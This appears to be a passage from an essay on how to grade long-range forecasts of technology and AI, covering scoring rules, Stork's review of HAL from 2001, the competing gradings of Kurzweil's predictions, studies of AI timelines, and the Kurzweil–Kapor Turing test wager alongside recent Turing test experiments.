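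Simple baselines are hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a large tournament about risks to humanity's survival. There was only weak evidence that the median forecast beat a prediction of "no change", and none that it beat an extrapolated trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suited the simple methods.

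Ambiguous cases can change the result as much as the choice of baseline. Suppose that ten of a forecaster's twenty claims are true, six are false and four are unclear. Leaving out the unclear claims gives a success rate of 62.5 per cent, but the actual rate could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if all four are false, to 70 per cent, if all four are true. If the forecaster gave each claim a 90 per cent probability, the Brier score is 0.25 when the unclear claims are counted as true and 0.41 when they are counted as false.

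### Date ranges and related predictions

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence is a claim, with an unstated level of confidence, that the event will happen between those years. Scoring the range as a single date at its midpoint would be wrong, because he never said 2017 or 2018 was especially likely.

In 1972 the statistician Robert Winkler published a score for such ranges that rewards accuracy and precision. If the forecaster allows a chance *α* of the event falling outside the range, the score is the width of the range in years plus 2/*α* for each year the event falls outside it. A lower score is better. Vinge's range is 25 years wide, so he scores 25 if the event happens inside it. If it happens in 2035 and "surprised" meant a one in ten chance, he scores 25 + 5 × 20 = 125. If "surprised" meant one in a hundred, he scores 1,025.

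A forecast can't be scored until the event happens, but the years that pass without it already provide some evidence. Suppose Vinge put 90 per cent on 2005 to 2030, spread evenly over the 26 years, and 5 per cent each on earlier and later dates. If the event had not happened by the end of 2025, 17.3 per cent would remain for 2026 to 2030 and 5 per cent for later, so the chance that his range was right would have fallen from 90 to 78 per cent (17.3/22.3). It would fall less for someone who expected the event late in the range.

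A forecaster with several successes may still have shown little skill if the predictions were related. Someone who guesses at random on ten independent yes-or-no questions has a 5.5 per cent chance of getting at least eight right. But if all ten depend on one fact, such as whether chips keep getting cheaper, that person has a 50 per cent chance of getting all ten right. A rough formula for the number of independent predictions that *n* related ones are worth is

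*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their outcomes. With *ρ* at 0.5, ten predictions are worth only 1.8. This is a serious problem for singularity forecasts, since so many of them rely on the price of computing.

### Stork's check of HAL

David Stork's project on HAL follows most of this procedure. Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke released *2001* in 1968. Clarke's novel gives 12 January 1997 as the date HAL became operational, and the film shows it running a spaceship four years later. In a talk about his book *HAL's Legacy* (1997), Stork asked where the film's makers had been optimistic, where they had been pessimistic, and what they had overlooked.

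Stork divided HAL into abilities instead of asking whether HAL as a whole existed, and he recruited specialists to assess them, among them Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team, Lenat and Kurzweil. Their judgments were expert, but specialists are not always independent graders. Stork wrote the lipreading chapter himself, and the University at Buffalo's *Lectures to Celebrate "Birthday" of Hal, The 2001 Computer* (1997) shows that he was lecturing on his own company's lipreading system at about the same time. His verdict that computers lagged behind HAL is more believable because it did not make his own work look better.

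When the film's date arrived a few years later, Stork (2001) gave his verdicts in *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001*, a keynote to a computer simulation conference. According to IJCAI's *Special events* (2001), he gave the same talk that August at a leading international AI conference, where many listeners could have corrected him. The table also shows the position in 2026.

| Ability | Reality compared with the film in 2001 (Stork) | In 2026 |
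|---|---|---|
| Chess | Ahead | Far ahead |
| Hardware | Ahead | Far ahead |
| Graphics | Ahead | Far ahead |
| Speech | Behind | About level |
| Language | Behind | About level in conversation |
| Vision | Behind | Close, but less reliable in unfamiliar scenes |
| Lipreading | Behind | Better than professionals in some tests; HAL's scene unproven |
| Planning | Behind | Strong in software work; unproven for running a spaceship alone |
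| Common sense | Behind | Much closer, with occasional strange mistakes |

The chess verdict is less impressive than it looks. HAL beats one of the astronauts, who is not a grandmaster, and Richard Greenblatt's program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already beaten an amateur in a tournament in 1967. The film's chess scene therefore required only a slight extension of what computers could do in 1968. By 2023, Donoho wrote, a sudden improvement in a human player's results raised suspicions of secret help from a computer.

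Speech and vision caught up through trained neural networks. In 2016 Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported a system that transcribed telephone conversations about as accurately as professionals. In vision, the roboticist Takeo Kanade had told Garfinkel in 1997 that programs could recognise a particular helmet but not helmets in general. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published a network that largely solved this example by matching pictures to descriptions in ordinary words.

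Common sense is harder to grade, because there is no agreed test. Lenat's example was a pair of sentences, "Fred saw the planes flying over Zurich" and "Fred saw the mountains flying over Zurich". To work out who or what is flying in each, a reader has to know that planes fly and mountains don't. A 2023 review by Vid Kocijan and colleagues reported that by 2019 language models scored over 90 per cent on a well-known set of similar puzzles. Models can achieve this partly by learning which words usually occur together, so a high score is good evidence of progress but doesn't show whether they have HAL's understanding.

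Lipreading is the most interesting case because one of the film's makers doubted it. Two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, and HAL reads their lips through the window. In Garfinkel's account, Clarke thought computers would never be able to read lips, because the image of a speaker does not contain enough information, but Kubrick insisted on the scene for dramatic effect. The phrase "not by 2001, not ever" is Garfinkel's, and his source was Stork. In a newspaper interview, *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, Stork said only that Clarke had found the scene implausible. A careful grader would look for Clarke's own words before marking him wrong about "ever".

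If Clarke meant that computers would never read lips, he was wrong. In 2017 Joon Son Chung and colleagues at Oxford and Google DeepMind tested a network on silent BBC broadcasts. It got about half the words right, while a professional lipreader got about a quarter. By 2023 Pingchuan Ma and colleagues had reduced the errors to about one word in five on recorded talks. But those speakers mostly faced the camera, whereas HAL saw the astronauts from the side, through a window. Many sounds also look alike on the lips, such as the first sounds in "pat", "bat" and "mat". The general claim that computers can read lips has come true, but HAL's feat belongs among the ambiguous cases.

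Stork also noted that the film missed laptops and pocket computers and made HAL as large as a school bus. That verdict needs some revision in 2026, because although ordinary computers did become small, the most capable AI models run in data centres much larger than a bus, and people reach them through their phones.

This progress doesn't make a failed forecast correct. If the film predicted HAL's language ability for 2001, it was wrong, and what AI can do in 2026 shows only that a forecast made 33 years ahead was off by about 25 years.

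### Whether a film is a forecast

Kubrick and Clarke gave no probabilities, and they included at least one ability that Clarke did not believe in. Clarke preferred to call the film's ideas visions rather than predictions. Storytellers also have reasons to show unlikely things, since a film about a computer that ran the ship without incident would have been dull. So the table grades the film's picture of the future and is weak evidence of Clarke's skill at forecasting.

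The film *2001* is still useful as evidence of what experts expected in the 1960s. Its makers consulted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and tried to show a computer that was plausible for 2001. In *HAL's Legacy*, a review of Stork's book, Yee (1997) argues that the film's mistakes about AI reflect the field's failed predictions more than the filmmakers' errors. Garfinkel agrees that researchers at the time thought they mainly lacked fast enough computers. But *2001* is famous partly because its makers took so much care over the science, so its record can't represent science fiction in general.

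Stork did make at least one dated forecast. In the interview about HAL, given while he was still writing his lipreading chapter, he said that chess chips could beat all but about 100 people, and that by 2001 computers would probably beat all but two or three. The forecast is well worded because it gives a number as well as a date. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 suggests that it was right or slightly cautious, although Vladimir Kramnik, one of the two rival world champions, still drew a match with a leading program in 2002.

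Stork also told Garfinkel that the hardware for HAL's abilities was available but the software and learning were missing. This was a claim about the state of AI at the time, and an early doubt about the hardware-parity argument. No singularity prediction by Stork has been found.

### What studies of long-range forecasts found

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. If "very likely" meant 90 per cent and 45 of the 100 came true, the Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50 per cent. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a much higher share than in any other field.

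Mullins's 2012 analysis was larger and more systematic. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), the article that came out of it, tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two had a statistically significant influence on accuracy: the method and the time horizon. Forecasts based on numerical trends did best at timing, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts did best at identifying events that would happen at all. Fye and colleagues found that timing errors were as often too late as too early, so technology forecasters in general were not biased towards optimism.

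Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than others, but the reason could not be determined from the data. New Space Economy suggests that forecasters have more measurements to extrapolate from in computing. If that is right, it supports Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power per dollar more than his forecasts of intelligence, for which nobody has an equally good series of measurements.

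The findings about method are less certain than they sound, because nobody assigned methods to questions at random. People who use numerical trends usually choose quantities that someone has measured for years, so their success may come from easier questions. Muehlhauser raises this problem about forecasting studies in general, and he also finds this study's "random guess" baseline unconvincing. Such a baseline works when a question has a fixed list of answers. For example, the psychologist Philip Tetlock could say that a chimpanzee throwing darts would get a three-way question right a third of the time. It is much less clear what a random guess would be for the year a technology first appears.

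In her 2018 study, Mullins tried to do better with forecasts at least ten years ahead. She registered the plan in advance, and Muehlhauser chose source documents whose authors had put substantial effort into their forecasts and seemed to know the task was difficult. The study still ran into the antenna problem. It also assigned a timing error of zero to some forecasts that nothing would change, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, although these forecasts included no timing. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results but said others could regrade the forecasts by a better method.

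Tetlock's long study of political experts avoided many of these faults, because he wrote the questions himself and collected probabilities. His published scores show only a small decline in accuracy for longer-range forecasts, although he is often quoted as saying that accuracy falls towards chance about five years ahead. The average gap between the experts' probabilities and what happened was about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and 16 for the longer ones, most of which looked three to five years ahead. The experts predicted about 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13 per cent at the longer. Open Philanthropy found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon in its own forecasts, but its staff chose what to predict and may have avoided the hardest long-range questions.

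None of these studies measures how well anyone can predict machines more intelligent than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate new ones against. The nearest substitute is long-range forecasts of ordinary technology, but most of those concern things that had close precedents.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets on the questions that divide them and keep public scorecards so that the losers have to admit they lost. For singularity predictions, Walsh and Yampolskiy could agree now on how much faster AI research would have to become for Walsh to concede, and on the date when Yampolskiy would concede if it hadn't sped up that much.

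## What graders found when the dates had passed

I. J. Good's 1965 prediction is the easiest to grade, because the century he named is over. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and nobody did. Good's machine had to excel at everything, so Deep Blue's victory at chess doesn't count. He had earlier guessed 1978, which was also wrong.

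Good's Brier score is 0.30 if he meant a 55 per cent chance and 0.81 if he meant 90 per cent. Someone who had said 10 per cent would have scored 0.01. One failure at slightly better than even odds is weak evidence against a forecaster. The size of Good's error is stronger evidence, because he was looking 35 years ahead and, 26 years after his deadline, nobody has shown that a machine meets his definition.

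Good was wrong about the date but largely right about what engineers would build. He expected artificial neural circuitry, and the most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Machines have also gone beyond translation and uninspired poetry, as he thought likely in 1962. His prediction of an intelligence explosion remains untested because the explosion was supposed to follow from a machine that doesn't exist yet.

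### Five gradings of Kurzweil

Kurzweil gave his graders much more to check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, and estimates of how much he got right range from 7 to 86 per cent.

The 86 per cent is his own figure. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 of the book's predictions for 2009 and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that the prediction would probably come true within a couple of years, and he counted those 12 as successes, for a total of 127 out of 147.

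Kurzweil defended this category by citing his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passed in 2033, he argued, he would lose the bet, but his vision would still be essentially correct, because Kapor really thought Kurzweil was wrong by centuries. This is a fair reply to someone who says "never", but a poor way to grade dates. Kurzweil himself wrote in the same essay that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing.

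Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, found the existing gradings unsatisfactory and recruited volunteers to do another. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) covers 172 statements about 2009 from the book, which nine people marked as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Each grader worked in a different random order. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172 statements. Of the 531 assessments, about three per statement, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false.

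A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia was harsher. Its grades were 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. These volunteers could choose which statements to grade, and most statements got only one grade.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, again using a random order and a five-point scale. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements, and most completed the whole list. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

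The lowest score comes from the programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited to support the 86 per cent figure. Luu judged 59 of the predictions clear enough to grade and found four correct.

| Grading | Statements | Graders | Delay allowed | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
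| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 about 2009 | Kurzweil | A couple of years | 86% | 2%, and 12% partly right |
| Armstrong, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | 9 volunteers | Two years | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia, 2013 | 171 of the same | Youtopia volunteers | Two years | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | 34 volunteers | None | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 from several books | Luu | None | 7% | 93% |

In the three volunteer gradings, "right" and "wrong" include the weak marks, and the figures are shares of all marks given. Alex Knapp also graded the 2009 predictions for Forbes, and according to The New Atlantis he found most of them wrong.

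### Why the percentages differ

Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the one from Armstrong's volunteers. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, Kurzweil's score is still 78 per cent, and Armstrong had also allowed two extra years. The way the two men divided the text into predictions doesn't explain much either. Even if all 25 additional statements on Armstrong's list were false and Kurzweil's 127 successes were genuine, the score would be 74 per cent.

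Most of the gap must come from how the graders interpreted the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry." He marked this correct, partly because people carried phones and music players in their pockets, and he illustrated the point with a jacket that has 18 pockets. Few readers in 1999 would have understood "embedded" that way. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on the desk to get close to a dozen, and he expected multi-core processors to make up the difference.

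His defence of "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" is stronger but flawed. He pointed out that the full passage was about devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions. That supports counting smartphones, but it excludes most of the cameras and music players he also counted. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* makes a similar complaint about a 2005 talk in which he said computers would "disappear" by 2010. He could defend this as technically correct because so many other products contain tiny processors.

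Armstrong ruled out this kind of reading in his instructions, also published in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He told graders to ask what someone hearing the prediction in 1999 would have imagined, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when the wording was ambiguous. This rule is better because a reader can only act on what a forecast seemed to mean at the time. But the volunteers may have got some facts wrong. Only about a quarter of their assessments included comments or reasons, whereas Kurzweil discussed each prediction and often cited sources.

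Armstrong told graders not to penalise trivial predictions, and this rule helped Kurzweil. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though intelligent roads hadn't arrived.

The 2019 figures are shares of all the marks given, although Slashdot presented them as shares of predictions. Suppose 100 people grade 100 predictions and 12 per cent of their marks are "true". They may all have marked the same 12 predictions "true", or each prediction may have received only 12 "true" marks. Luu objected to adding up the marks this way and noted that only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average mark that rounds to "true".

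*Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, repeated the calculation without the graders who had left large gaps. It confirmed the figure of 3, but also found 6 predictions with a median mark of "true", 8 with an average mark better than "weakly true", and 14 for which "true" was the most common mark. So between 3 and 13 per cent of the predictions were true, depending on the method. Luu called the original 12 per cent nonsensical, which is too strong. Most of the volunteers graded every prediction, so the figure is a reasonable estimate of how often a typical volunteer would call one of them true.

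Honest graders disagreed about Kurzweil's prediction that cochlear implants would be in widespread use by 2019. Luu, the harshest grader overall, accepted it. The most common mark from Armstrong's volunteers was also "true", but many chose "weakly false" or "false", probably because they understood "very effective" and "widely used" differently.

People who grade their own predictions tend to score well. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a blog post by another futurist, reports that 66 per cent of a set of his own forecasts from the 1990s were correct and 22 per cent "essentially correct". Luu describes another futurist who gave himself five out of ten, while most readers on the forum Hacker News gave him zero. Kurzweil was right, though, that critics can also be selective. One listed only three of his accurate predictions and five supposedly false ones.

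Luu's 7 per cent is not directly comparable with the other scores, because the Wikipedia list begins with a prediction for 1985 and draws on several books. Luu also notes that the list leaves out the chess prediction, one of Kurzweil's best.

### Four predictions under three sets of rules

The table applies each grader's rules to four of Kurzweil's predictions. Some verdicts are inferred from those rules because not every grader judged every prediction.

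| Prediction | What happened | Kurzweil's rules | Armstrong's rules | Luu's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion by 1998 | Deep Blue won in 1997 | Correct | True | True |
| A top supercomputer performs 20 petaflops by 2009 | Sequoia, in 2012 | Essentially correct | False | False |
| People commonly use translating telephones by 2009 | First phone apps in 2009; translated calls from 2014 | Correct or essentially correct | False or weakly false | False |
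| Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye by 2019 | Still not routine in 2026 | Wrong | False | False |

The chess prediction comes from Kurzweil's 1990 book. He gives its deadline as 1998 and Luu gives it as 2000, but the prediction was correct under either deadline.

One critic called the supercomputer prediction "laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was only a few years off, and both had a point. In November 2009 the fastest machine reached about 1.8 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second), one-eleventh of the speed he had predicted. But supercomputers were improving so quickly that IBM's Sequoia reached a peak of 20 petaflops less than three years later. Armstrong's two-year allowance ended in 2011, when the fastest machine ran at about half the predicted speed. With a three-year allowance, the prediction would have passed.

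None of the five gradings included a baseline, but one is easy to calculate for this prediction. The fastest computer on the Top500 list went from 60 billion operations a second in June 1993 to 1.34 trillion in November 1998, shortly before Kurzweil's book came out. Extending that trend for another 11 years gives a prediction of about 0.7 petaflops, which is too low by a factor of 2.4. That error is much smaller than Kurzweil's, even though this was supposed to be his strongest subject.

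Whether Kurzweil's prediction of a translating telephone came true on time depends on what counts as "commonly" used. He conceded that no such product was on sale in June 2009, but pointed out that several translation apps were available by December and that one briefly topped the iPhone chart in Japan. Those apps had only just gone on sale, so they were not yet in common use. Microsoft began offering spoken translation in Skype calls in December 2014, and Apple added it to ordinary calls on some iPhones in 2025. Luu, grading an older version of the prediction, wrote in 2022 that the technology still worked poorly but could help a tourist get around. By then the prediction had arguably come true, though many years late.

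Every volunteer who graded the prediction about three-dimensional calls marked it false. The volunteers were just as unanimous about four other predictions, all of which also concerned virtual reality or simulated touch. The prediction with the best average mark was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

### Other futurists

Luu also graded other people from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and most did no better than Kurzweil. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent of his predictions right in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent. Most predictions by Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were too vague to score. For comparison, Luu included some forecasters remembered as accurate. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got four and a half out of nine for predictions about his own industry, and the economist Bryan Caplan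 had won all 23 of his public bets.

Luu concluded that accurate forecasters know their subject in depth and study their own mistakes, while poor ones apply one or two big ideas to everything. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Luu chose the successful forecasters partly because they had been successful, and Yegge mostly predicted only five to ten years ahead. Caplan's perfect record comes from betting against other people's wild claims. He bet, for example, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. Someone who only takes safe bets can have an excellent record and still say very little about the future.

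Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), reached a much more favourable verdict. He asked a small firm, Arb Research, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were the most famous science fiction writers of their time, and the graders used only their non-fiction, so their reputation for storytelling would not favour the predictions that came true. For predictions at least 30 years ahead, the results were:

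| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Score without the ambiguous cases | Score if these count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. Of the predictions the graders considered difficult, Asimov got 10 out of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 out of 17.

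Luu objected that near misses should count as wrong and that some of the "correct" predictions were hardly predictions. One said only that computers "may well" end up fostering human creativity. Counting near misses as wrong lowers the scores but doesn't change the overall pattern, as the last column of the table shows. The vague wording is a more serious problem, because it could also have inflated the number of predictions graded correct.

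Karnofsky rated Kurzweil's own record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", and found his predictions too aggressive overall. He judged Kahn and Wiener, who got about 45 per cent of their 100 predicted innovations right, less harshly than Muehlhauser had. He thought their record showed that people can make interesting long-range predictions that are right nearly half the time, even if they are far too confident about them. He was right to distinguish overconfidence from ignorance, but he wanted to show that people should take forecasts about advanced AI seriously, and he had no measure of how often a sensible person would have been right by guessing.

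### Predictions of when AI would arrive

The predictions by Kurzweil and the science fiction writers covered many subjects, from laptops to Mars. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied predictions about AI alone. Two researchers had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, including 95 timelines for the arrival of human-level AI. The paper, which is on Open Philanthropy's website, treats these timelines separately from other types of prediction, such as plans for building an AI.

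More than a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Good's guess of 1978 and Shane Legg's median of 2028 fall in this window, and Kurzweil's 30-year forecast from 1999 lies just outside it. A cynical explanation is that forecasters choose about 20 years because it is soon enough to excite people but too distant for anyone to hold them to it. Selection may also be responsible, since people who expect AI in 200 years have little reason to publish a date.

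The cluster shows that many forecasters learned little from earlier failures, but it can't show that the latest forecast is wrong. If someone says "in 20 years" every year, the predicted dates will be too early for decades, right once, and then too late.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and that both groups' predictions resembled those that had already failed. People often cited this as evidence that AI researchers know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive. But in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts announced that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error did not affect the cluster, which doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

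AI Impacts grouped the predictors and found that people working on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. This doesn't show which group knows more, since people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it.

The third question was whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time for them to see it, a suspicion known as the Maes–Garreau law. Kurzweil seems to fit, since he would turn 81 in 2029. Armstrong and Sotala assumed that each predictor would live to 80, compared the resulting year of death with the predicted date for AI, and found no sign of the pattern. AI Impacts later tested the law another way. If it held, younger people would predict a longer wait than older people, but age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait.

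In a talk about the study, Armstrong concluded that forecasters should widen their error bars. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which he later wrote with Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, examines five well-known claims about AI, including those in Kurzweil's 1999 book.

### Whether success in one subject counts in another

The best reason to apply Kurzweil's record to machine intelligence is that he used one method for everything. He derived his forecasts of phones, chess and human-level AI from the falling price of computing, so each result partly tests the same reasoning. A forecaster's bad habits probably carry over too, and one who overstates progress in medicine may well do the same in AI. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. According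 to Luu, the true increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and by 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date for the faster rise to 2029.

A forecaster's successes are weaker evidence about his singularity prediction than his failures are. Kurzweil was right that portable computers would become much lighter and thinner, but a manufacturer with no opinion about thinking machines could have predicted the same. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly unadventurous, such as that there would be no great economic collapse. Even an excellent forecast of computing power does not cover software, the part of Kurzweil's argument that critics doubted most.

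A single percentage also hides differences between subjects. One commenter on Armstrong's results observed in 2020 that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon in computer chips by 2019, which did not happen, but speech recognition and machine translation had become good enough for everyday use. He also expected neural networks and genetic algorithms, programs that improve by variation and selection, to be in wide use by then. He was right about neural networks, though many researchers would have dismissed the idea when he made the prediction.

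This short list of software predictions is much better evidence for judging his claims about machine intelligence than the 86 or the 7 per cent. His date for chess was a year too late, his date for translated phone calls was at least five years too early, and he was right about neural networks by the date he gave. He predicted the direction of AI well, but his timing was uneven, with no constant delay that could be used to correct his later dates. None of these predictions was about machines that design better machines, so the list is a much better test of his forecasts of what AI can do than of his forecast of a singularity.

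## Judging the forecasts for 2029 and 2045 before they fall due

Nobody can give a final score to Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI until the end of 2029, to Vinge's outer limit for superhuman intelligence until the end of 2030, or to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity until 2045. But each forecast requires other things to happen first, and an observer can check some of them now. The observer can list what must be true by the forecast date, find a measure for each item, and write down beforehand which results would raise or lower confidence in the forecast.

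People who skip the last step can easily read any result as support for what they already believe. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a result justifies:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the forecast is right)/(chance of the result if it is wrong).

Someone who gives a forecast even odds, and then sees a result that is four times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, should move to odds of four to one, or 80 per cent. Another fall in chip prices would hardly change the odds of the 2029 forecast being right, because people who think human-level AI is decades away expect cheaper chips too.

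| Forecast | What must happen | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029, Turing test | A computer passes as human in two-hour interviews | Practised judges do no better than chance in tests of an hour or more | Practised judges reliably spot the machine |
| 2029, human level | Machines do most intellectual work, including long projects | AI completes projects lasting weeks without help | Success stays limited to short, tidy tasks |
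| 2030, Vinge | Machines exceed human intelligence | AI beats the best specialists in most fields | It beats them in only a few |
| 2045, runaway progress | Better AI speeds up AI research by more each time | Progress quickens while spending on computers is steady | AI does more of the research but progress doesn't quicken |
| 2045, Kurzweil's merger | Computers in the brain greatly extend human thought | An implant improves a healthy person's reasoning | Implants only restore lost abilities |

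### The wager between Kurzweil and Kapor

Kurzweil's Turing test prediction has unusually detailed criteria for settling it because he bet on it. In 2002 Mitch Kapor predicted that no machine would have passed the test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

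*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three (Kurzweil, Kapor and someone with a middle position, or their stand-ins) appoints three judges and three people to compete with the computer. The judges must not know these people, even by reputation. Each judge spends two hours interviewing each of the four candidates by text message, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life histories.

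Each judge then labels every candidate as human or machine and ranks the four candidates from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

The ranking condition is harder to meet. Suppose the computer is as convincing as the people, so the judges rank the candidates at random, and each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The computer would then convince at least two judges 84 per cent of the time but meet the ranking condition only 56 per cent of the time.

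Kurzweil's rules also omit how many trials the computer must pass in a test session, which has at least three. If there are three independent trials, a perfectly humanlike computer has an 18 per cent chance of passing all of them, 59 per cent of passing at least two and 92 per cent of passing at least one. The committee's choice of pass mark could decide the bet, so it would be fairer to make it before anyone knows the results. Kurzweil may also call for earlier sessions if he finds the money, and a failure in one would not lose him the bet.

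Kurzweil has favoured a demanding Turing test, although an easier one would help his forecast. In 2014 the organisers of a London contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test by convincing a third of its judges. Kurzweil found the program lacking, published his own conversation with it, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. He also said in *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that he did not think fifteen minutes was long enough for a test.

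### What the experiments have found

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported in 2025 and describe in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then had to decide which was the human. The 284 participants, who were students in San Diego and workers recruited online, played 1,023 games.

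The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of its games when the researchers told it to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 got 56 per cent with the same instructions. With only a short instruction to convince the judge that it was human, GPT-4.5 got 36 per cent and LLaMa-3.1 got 38 per cent.

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. Judges facing the prompted GPT-4.5 were right 27 per cent of the time, so his forecast came true about 25 years late.

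That result does not settle the wager. The typical conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, while the wager calls for two-hour interviews, which are almost thirty times as long. The judges were ordinary participants, whereas the wager's committee can look for people who are good at identifying machines. The persona is no reason to reject the result, since the wager allows every candidate to play a role.

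| | Wager | Jones and Bergen, first studies | Jones and Bergen, longer study | Finnish test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours per candidate | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 to 100 minutes per game |
| Typical exchange | Not specified | 8 messages | 22 messages | 5 questions |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Students and online workers | Online workers | Volunteers from a university database |
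| Best model's result | Due by the end of 2029 | Chosen as the human in 73% of games | Chosen in 59% | Judges right in 47%, wrong in 44%, undecided in 8% |

Jones and Bergen then ran a study with fifteen-minute conversations. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, which the judges chose over the real person 59 per cent of the time. The fall from 73 per cent could be due to the change of model as well as the extra time.

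LLaMa-3.1 allows a better comparison, because both studies tested it with the same persona. Online workers chose it over the real person in 65 per cent of five-minute games and still did so in 56 per cent of fifteen-minute games. With about 150 games in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it is only weak evidence that more time helps the judges.

In May 2026 two Finnish researchers, Segersven and Henttonen, ran much longer games, described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). They expected GPT-5.2 to do badly in Finnish, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday speech differs greatly from the written language. The judges nevertheless did no better than chance. The model had written its own instructions, so its performance could not be credited to instructions written by the researchers.

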